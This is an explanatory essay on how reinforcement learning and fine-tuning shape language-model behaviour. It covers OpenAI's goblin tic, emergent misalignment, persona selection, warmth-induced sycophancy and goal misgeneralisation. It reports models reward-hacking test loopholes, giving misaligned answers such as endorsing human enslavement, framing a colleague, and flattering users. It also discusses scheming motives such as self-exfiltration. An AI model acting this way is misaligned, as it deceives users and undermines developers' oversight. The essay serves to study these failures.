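*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a response by other researchers, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the three conditions too strict. It proposes defining the syndrome by the traits that domesticated animals share, whatever caused them. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply that the evidence is weak even under this definition, partly because the "wild" animals in many comparisons do not represent the real ancestors well. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from the first domestic horses.

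Skull measurements fit the argument about origins. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that skulls differed more between wild and farmed foxes than between selected and unselected farm foxes, though the samples were small. Belyaev's general idea has better support from other species. *The domestication of the larynx* cites an experiment in which wild-caught rats bred only for tameness also changed in physiology and brain chemistry. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* reports a change in play in the wild ancestors of chickens. Selecting for tameness can therefore change other traits, but the fox results do not show that it produces floppy ears or patchy coats.

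The three conditions are also useful for language models. Before attributing a habit to training, a researcher can check whether the model had the habit before that training, whether a comparable model without the training shows it less often, and whether it occurs mainly in answers that show the rewarded behaviour.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI made similar checks when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include both words in the search. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, although the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

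The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The personality's instructions partly explain this, because they called for "playful use of language" and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. But mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

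OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without creature words pointed to the reward for the Nerdy style, which favoured the words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI describes the cause in two slightly different ways. It says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which would be selection *for* the creatures. It also says it rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain the tic, which would be selection *of* the creatures. In the two-trait equation, creature words have a positive β of their own under the first description, but need only covary with playfulness under the second. The comparison fits both, because the answers differed in more than one word.

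Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. For example, if the rate under the Nerdy instructions had tripled from 3% to 9%, a rate of 0.04% elsewhere would have risen to about 0.12%. One would expect this if training raised the odds of creature words generally, perhaps by strengthening a persona the model adopts with or without the instructions. The increase elsewhere would be easy to miss in a small sample of answers, but it would mean many more mentions in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

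A second process probably amplified the habit. The reward made creature words more common in the answers the model wrote during training, and OpenAI reused some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model then learned everything in those answers, including the goblins, whether or not they had anything to do with why an answer was chosen. This made it more likely to write creature words again, even without the original reward.

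OpenAI found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", like "goblin", had become verbal tics in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but that most uses of "frog" were justified.

In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, where the habit was most common, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It had learned the habit and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

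OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction OpenAI added to Codex, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the habit.

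### The same credit for every token

A reward for playfulness can make a model use the word "goblin" more often because of how training distributes credit within an answer. In runs like DeepSeek's, an answer is scored only when it is complete, and the score does not show which tokens contributed to it. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, therefore gives every token in an answer the same credit, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains. Some other algorithms train a second network to estimate each token's credit, but this takes a lot of computation for large language models.

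If four answers in a group of 16 are right, each right answer counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. When a right answer contains a joke, the update makes both the joke and the correct algebra more likely, while a joke in a wrong answer becomes less likely. If jokes have nothing to do with being right, they appear on average in three wrong answers for every right one, so the effects cancel. Over a small number of answers they may not cancel, and an irrelevant habit can still become more or less common by chance.

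The effects also don't cancel when a habit is more common in answers that score well. Suppose half of a model's answers are playful and score 1, while the rest are plain and score 0. Creature words appear in 10% of the playful answers and 2% of the plain ones, so 6% of all answers contain them. Five in six of those answers are playful, so answers with creature words score 0.83 on average, compared with 0.5 for all answers. Training will make creature words more common even though the reward doesn't depend on them.

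This effect has a limit. Playful answers with creature words score no better than playful answers without them, so under the replicator equation the ratio between the two stays at one to nine. As the plain answers disappear, the share of answers with creature words rises from 6% to 10% and then stops. A habit that grows well beyond such a limit probably has another cause, such as a direct reward or fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Researchers could check by counting creature words only among equally playful answers. An increase there would mean that playfulness does not fully explain the habit.

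### When the update rule is the cause

Sometimes a new behaviour comes from the training algorithm rather than from the reward or anything that comes with it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Liu and colleagues traced part of this kind of growth to a single division in GRPO's formula, though many people had taken R1-Zero's longer answers as a sign that it was learning to reason.

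GRPO divides the credit for each answer by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer of 200 tokens with a credit of −0.6 gets −0.003 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with the same credit gets −0.0006. The update therefore pushes each token of the shorter answer down five times as hard, which leaves long wrong answers relatively more common. Among right answers, the stronger push favours short ones, so a model will tend to write long answers if it is often wrong.

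Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school competition mathematics with each method, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Answers grew longer under both methods while scores were improving, so not all of the growth was an artefact. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on test questions without reducing accuracy.

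*RL in Name Only* (2025) reports a related result with a simpler training method. Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on right ones, which is consistent with the wrong answers causing the lengthening.

Five popular open-source versions of PPO had the same flaw. They divided the loss by the length of the response, although the PPO formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code. In pretraining, every block of text has the same length, so dividing by length only changes the scale. In reinforcement learning, the lengths vary, so the division favours long wrong answers over short ones.

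Inspecting the reward would not have revealed the problem. Adding a thousand pointless words to a wrong answer leaves its score at 0, so changing only the answer's length and scoring it again would show no preference for length. Liu and colleagues found the cause by reading the formula, and confirmed it by training with the same reward under a different update rule.

They also checked whether R1-Zero's habit of reviewing its own work was new. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already reconsidered its work in some answers. One included the words "awkward silence" followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking." As with the friendly foxes of Prince Edward Island, the trait existed before selection began. R1-Zero did reconsider more often than the base model, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more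 accurate.

Later work disagrees about how much the division matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats Dr. GRPO as a standard fix. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers from a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO tended to be longer than right ones, though harder questions may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a newer algorithm that also divides by length but clips whole answers rather than single tokens. In GSPO, this clipping gives right answers most of the influence on training, and the model's answers tend to keep getting shorter.

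## How training on one behaviour brings out others

OpenAI's goblins appeared in the rewarded answers and spread to others that the reward did not cover. Training on one behaviour can also bring out another that appears nowhere in the training examples. A model trained to write flawed code may start to praise Nazi ideology, and one trained to sound kinder may get more facts wrong. One common explanation starts from pretraining, where a model learns which behaviours tend to go together in people and fictional characters.

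### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an unexplained security flaw. On new requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who complained about a husband.

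On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, as judged by another copy of GPT-4o. The original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended more on what the code implied about whoever wrote it than on the code itself.

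The effect also occurs with training data other than code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue almost 15,000 number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting dataset. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. A model fine-tuned on them also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the number tasks. Similarly, the insecure-code models, including ones that had seemed unaffected, misbehaved more when the prompt made them answer in a Python template.

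A test in an ordinary format can miss misalignment caused by training on harmful examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who diluted the harmful examples with harmless ones or trained the model on harmless data afterwards. The model no longer showed misalignment on general tests, but it still did on prompts that resembled the original training data.

Rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the questions asked. One referee, whose comments appear in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on a set of pre-registered questions. The effect is real, but 20% is not a typical rate.

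### Competing explanations

Loss of refusal can't fully explain the result, although the same referee thought earlier work on refusal already did. Researchers had found that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so training on a narrow dataset might turn refusal off everywhere. The insecure-code models, however, usually still refused explicit requests for harm. Models trained to stop refusing did comply with such requests, but they did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

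*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the remaining explanations into three groups, which attribute the effect to a harmful persona already in the model, to the intent implied by the training data, or to the training process itself. The first two are compatible, since the implied intent could determine which persona training strengthens.

Experiments on activations support the idea that the persona exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that were present before fine-tuning and shared across four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment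 with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) similarly lowered and raised misalignment by adjusting single features, which they linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, among other things.

These interventions show that the directions affect behaviour and do not merely correlate with it. They are weaker evidence that each direction represents a character, since a general tendency towards harmful text might produce the same results. Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. The persona explanation does not obviously predict this difference.

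Training could favour broad changes because they are easier to learn. A model might learn to write insecure code only when someone asks for code, or it might become more harmful in general. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of research, the general solution fits the training data better and withstands disturbance better than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in search of a narrower solution, but none produced a model that fitted the data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

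Some reported features of emergent misalignment may be artefacts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the dataset. Earlier work had suggested that training on a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

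### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop the persona explanation into a general account of AI assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. To predict what training on a particular answer will do, one asks what sort of character would give that answer in that situation. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, including in its other traits.

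The strictest version of the account treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than honest. Suppose also that a malicious programmer inserts an unrequested security flaw half the time, while an honest one does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After two examples, the two characters are about equally likely, and after four, the probability of malice is 99%. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds would not change. This matches the teaching comparison and underlies inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting.

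The arithmetic is the same as for a habit that selection favours tenfold in each round. By this arithmetic, 6,000 examples should leave almost no doubt about malice, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time, which is a problem for the strict version. The low rate does not refute the general idea, because careless and sarcastic programmers also write flawed code, and a malicious character need not answer every question harmfully. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

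There are several other kinds of evidence. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Another model learned from documents that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told that it was Pangolin, it responded in German without having seen an example. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and no plausible reward in training would have encouraged it.

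There is also evidence from inside the networks. OpenAI researchers found a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

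Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased. Features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those created by later training, so current methods may find a disproportionate number of pretraining features. Some behaviour also doesn't resemble any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then apologised and confirmed it again. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed attempt to simulate a consistent character. They may be right, but this makes their account harder to refute, because any behaviour that isn't human-like can be explained as a failed simulation instead of counting as evidence against it.

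### Whether there is anything behind the character

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how assistants behave today. It expresses less confidence that personas explain this behaviour completely or will remain a good explanation of it.

The main rival view is that the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. People usually picture such a network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, we could understand the Assistant perfectly and still not know what the system might do in unfamiliar situations. At the other extreme is the view that the network has no aims and runs the character like an operating system.

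Between these extremes, training might teach the network a simple rule for choosing between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though neither character lies.

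One experiment is hard to explain if the network only predicts text. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message rather than write the Assistant's reply. In the message, the user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, the model would help to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The experiment does not show why. The network might have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences might have leaked into the other text the network writes.

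Other evidence counts against a strong form of the shoggoth view, in which the network pursues its own goals whenever it is not playing the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it wrote surrounding text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. If the strong view were right, we would expect some sign of the network's own goals in such text, but Marks and colleagues usually see none.

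Enough reinforcement learning could turn the Assistant into something that no longer behaves like any character in the pretraining text. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch pursue goals effectively without any human character to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse characters because the models have already learned them and they fit the training tasks well. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. But a bat's wing has the same bones as a human arm and works differently, which suggests that a reused character could also change a great deal with training.

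*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for the sake of argument but raises a related objection. Pretraining text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how such a character behaves. The essay argues that the result probably wouldn't match what people would want after reflection. One reader replied that motives strengthened during earlier training would mostly persist as the model improved. Experiments on current models can test whether training on one trait of a character brings out its others, but they can't settle this disagreement.

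### Behavioural couplings

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Behavioral Couplings* with characters they had invented, so that they controlled what the models could know about them. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, another AI model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two open models to predict the words, as in pretraining.

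After this, the models never or almost never showed either of a character's two behaviours. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours, such as explaining science like a duck. The other behaviour then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models trained on the questions and answers but not the documents. Hahm and colleagues call such a link a behavioural coupling.

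To check whether any further training would bring out the hidden behaviours, the researchers trained one of the models on similar behaviours that the documents did not describe, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse or a classroom teacher. The hidden behaviours then appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% when they trained the same model on the behaviour from the documents.

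Part of this selectivity may have come directly from the documents. For Acaciawl, a character that likes owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for Ducky had no such rule, and the alternatives still brought out its hostility to friendship in at most 4% of answers. The Ducky result is therefore clearer evidence that the models linked specific behaviours.

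Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about new characters who shared the second behaviour, B, and also had a third, C. No document described A and C together, but training one of the models on A still brought out C:

| Character | A: trained behaviour | B: shared behaviour | C: third behaviour | Rate of C after training on A | Rate of A after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
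| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | Names Gumi, in South Korea, as its favourite city | 100% | 100% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Aims to conquer humanity | Wants a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, around Polaris | 71% | 97% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a duck | Discourages human friendships | Recommends whisky as a present for classmates | 64% | 0% |

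The last column comes from a separate experiment without the third behaviour, in which the researchers trained on B and measured A.

A developer who found a model recommending whisky to schoolchildren could search every training document for a connection with ducks and find none. They would see the cause only by considering two sets of documents together.

In terms of the breeder's equation for two traits, the documents create something like a genetic covariance between A and B, so training on A also raises B as a correlated response. But A does not necessarily covary with C just because A covaries with B and B covaries with C. If the correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. If both are 0.9, it must be at least 0.62. Hahm and colleagues used documents that tied each pair of behaviours closely together, so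 weaker associations in ordinary text may not link A to C as reliably.

A covariance also works in both directions, which makes Ducky's zero in the last column surprising. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the answers used for this training discouraged friendship in plain prose and so taught the model not to sound like a duck. In the equation, direct selection against A would then outweigh the correlated response.

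Instructions can also bring out a coupled behaviour without further training. When the researchers told the models to show the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. They could also prevent a coupled behaviour from emerging by training the model against it first, which reduced its rate to zero, but this worked only because they already knew which behaviour to remove.

### Warmth and sycophancy

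Hahm and colleagues had to create their couplings, but pretraining text already contains many associations between human traits. People who want to seem kind often soften unpleasant truths, so a model trained to sound warm might also become less willing to correct someone.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained GPT-4o and four open models to give warmer answers. They collected 3,667 answers from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. After training on the rewritten answers, the models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when users stated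 a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors. The warm models had not generally lost ability either. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest model did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

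The result suggests that training for warmth may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, alongside the reward based on users' ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues did not reward agreement with users, and they trained their models on answers meant to be as accurate as the originals. Removing a reward for flattery may therefore not prevent sycophancy if developers still train a model to be warm.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, or that earlier training on people's preferences had already linked warmth to lower honesty. Their experiment does not separate these explanations, because all five models had been through such training. They suggest that training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might break this link, but they did not test it.

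### Reward hacking in open models

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward-hack in its training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The persona account could explain this, since someone who cheats on tests may be dishonest in other ways. But outside researchers did not have Anthropic's models or training environments, so they could not tell how much the result depended on them.

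In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two sizes of the Allen Institute's Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Each model had to solve programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. For example, a program could end early with a signal that its tests had passed, or return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer.

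Some models received a description of the loopholes in the prompt, with an instruction not to use them. Others first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the loopholes, a method called synthetic document finetuning. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The baseline matters because training can change a model's answers even if it never cheats. The smaller Olmo model did drift slightly towards misalignment in the baseline run.

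When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to hack under most settings. Both Olmo models also learned to hack when they knew about the loopholes only from documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents rarely used the hacks without encouragement. The GPT-OSS models may have tried them too rarely for the reward to have any effect, as with the small model that never learned its film quotation.

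Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. In the documents-only runs, the highest average misalignment rate across six tests was 12.8%, for a small Olmo model. Almost 11 of those percentage points came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In the prompted runs, the larger GPT-OSS model showed almost no increase over the baseline. The researchers also accidentally ran a version with both the documents and the prompts. All four models learned to hack in that version, and misalignment rose significantly in three but fell significantly in the larger GPT-OSS model.

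The documents about hacking significantly raised misalignment in two of the models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own model. Part of the final misalignment in those runs may therefore come from reading about hacking rather than from being rewarded for it. The study confirms that learning to hack can spread to other misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

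### How much the persona account predicts

The best evidence for the persona account comes from experiments in which researchers predicted the side effect beforehand. Hahm and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on work by Marks and colleagues, and the models Hahm and colleagues trained could easily have learned only the trained behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues took their hypothesis from research on human communication, but it also follows from the persona account.

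The insecure code result surprised even specialists, and the explanation came afterwards. Several kinds of programmer might write such code. A malicious one might want to enslave humanity, but a careless one would not, and the explanation gives no rule for deciding which of them training will strengthen. The same weakness appears in explanations of why misalignment did not rise in the larger GPT-OSS model. Perhaps its earlier training had given it a more stable character, or perhaps it treated the hacks as part of a game. Both explanations are plausible, but someone could have invented an equally plausible one if misalignment had risen.

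The account also gives no way to calculate how often a side effect will occur, but measurements can help with prediction. Zhang and colleagues could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would become by measuring its activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears inside and outside the subject of its training. After a statistical transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the two rates often fall along a straight line. A developer could use such a line and early results to estimate how often the persona will appear outside that subject, but would still need to know which behaviour to measure.

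The persona account is most useful here. A developer can list the kinds of people who would plausibly give the new answers, along with their other traits, and test for those traits before and after training. The list will sometimes be wrong. For Ducky, a developer would correctly predict that training on the duck voice also produces hostility to friendship, but would wrongly predict that training on hostility to friendship also produces the duck voice, which appeared in none of 100 answers.

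## Why good behaviour does not reveal its motive

Applying the persona account means considering what kind of character would give a particular answer, and often several kinds would. One programmer may write careful code to help customers, another to earn a bonus, and a third to gain access to the company's bank account later. A manager who sees only the code cannot tell their motives apart and will pay all three the same.

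Reward in training depends on what a model does, so two motives that lead to the same behaviour there receive the same reward, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A motive here is a tendency to choose actions that lead to a particular result. Describing a model this way helps predict what it will do, but doesn't imply that it has feelings or a single lasting goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

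The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network agent to play it, rewarding the agent only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

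Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. One formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour there must be more probable for a system pursuing some goal than for a system pursuing none. An agent that just fell into the first pit in a game would meet only the first condition.

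The reward was correct, unlike in reward hacking, since running right never earned anything by itself. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same score in every training level, so the score did not depend on which goal the agent followed.

A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

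In this case, the fix required only a small change to training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. In a similar game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, they had to vary the cheese's position over a much larger area before the mouse stopped relying on location.

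When the reward fits several goals equally well, the system's prior helps determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape usually mattered more than colour. A developer could not have predicted either result from the reward, because it was the same whether the agent followed colour or shape.

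Something useful only as a means can also become a goal. In one game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

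### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen set out the behavioural selection model, a way to reason about which motives training is likely to produce. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that affects the AI's actions, perhaps only in some situations. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that moves its arm towards any rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the AI's actions depend on it. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

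To work out which patterns will gain, Mallen draws a graph of causes and effects. The example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after training → long-term results

The agent's actions determine its code, and the code determines how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives. A higher reward strengthens the patterns behind those actions, so those patterns have more influence when people use the finished model. That influence has further effects, which may include opportunities for the AI to gain money or power.

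A system can aim at any point on this graph. If it aims only to pass the correct tests, it will neglect the reward model and any tests that contain mistakes, and so miss some of the reward that a system aiming at reward itself would get.

An AI can receive high reward even if it aims at something that does not cause reward. Suppose an AI tries to raise the reward figure in a log file. If passing tests is the best way to do that, the AI receives as much reward as it would with any other motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, the edit brings it no reward. Whether this motive leads to high reward therefore depends on what the AI can do, and could change as the AI becomes more capable.

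Mallen identifies three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum reward:

| Motive | What it aims at | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, influence after training, or something else that closely causes selection | It aims at whatever gets it selected | Probably continues to do what seems rewarded |
| Scheming | A result that it can bring about only if it is selected, such as long-term power | Behaving well now preserves its influence for later | Tries to gain power |
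| A mixture of narrower drives | Several things that together earn the full reward | Each drive handles part of the training | Depends on the drives |

Reward-seeking is the main example of fitness-seeking, but another kind, influence-seeking, aims at influence over the finished model. The two usually behave alike. Mallen describes a test that could tell them apart, in which developers convincingly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An influence-seeker refuses, because accepting would put its influence at risk.

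Scheming has disadvantages that the table leaves out. A schemer may mistake a developer's trap for a real opportunity and give itself away. It may also see ways to reach its goal that make it less likely to be selected, such as copying its own weights to another computer.

A model with a mixture of narrow drives is likely to do worse in a new training environment that none of them fits. If the model can still work out what the environment rewards, training will strengthen more general motives, including reward-seeking. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough.

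#### Why the intended motive can lose

Developers usually want a model to be motivated to follow their instructions. This motive is missing from the table because it does not always lead to the highest reward. For example, if a test contains a mistake, a model that follows the developers' intentions will fail it.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. The average reward is therefore 0.8 for honest work and 1 for cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model on the calculated path learns honest work first and shifts towards cheating only with further training. With small random samples, runs that start from the same point can differ, and some learn to cheat early because a few cheating attempts happened to come up at the beginning.

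The intended motive may survive if training stops before reaching the highest possible reward, as Mallen thinks it usually does. It may also remain dominant if a few narrow, unintended drives determine behaviour in the cases where acting on it would lose reward. Developers also choose which trained models to release, which can favour models that have the intended motive or models that are better at imitating it.

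### Whether training produces a desire for reward

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training need not produce a reward-seeker, even though one would do well in training. Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that the reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish and moving towards it. None of these needs to represent reward. Turner concludes that reward does not specify what the trained system values, and that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal".

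The argument shows that an agent can earn a high reward without aiming at it, as the CoinRun agent did. The prediction that agents will not come to value reward is a much stronger claim. A language model is trained beforehand on text about reward models and graders, so it can reason about them during reinforcement learning. If this reasoning leads to better scores, the update strengthens it, just as it strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish. Turner later specified that the argument concerns algorithms such as PPO, which strengthen actions directly and do not plan with a model of the world. But language models trained with such algorithms can still plan in their written reasoning.

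In Mallen's terms, Turner describes a mixture of narrow drives. The behavioural selection model allows for this outcome, but also for reward-seeking and scheming, which could fit the reward equally well.

### What the reward leaves to the prior

If several motives earn the same reward, other influences must determine which one the system develops. Mallen calls these influences priors, and they do not all favour the same motive.

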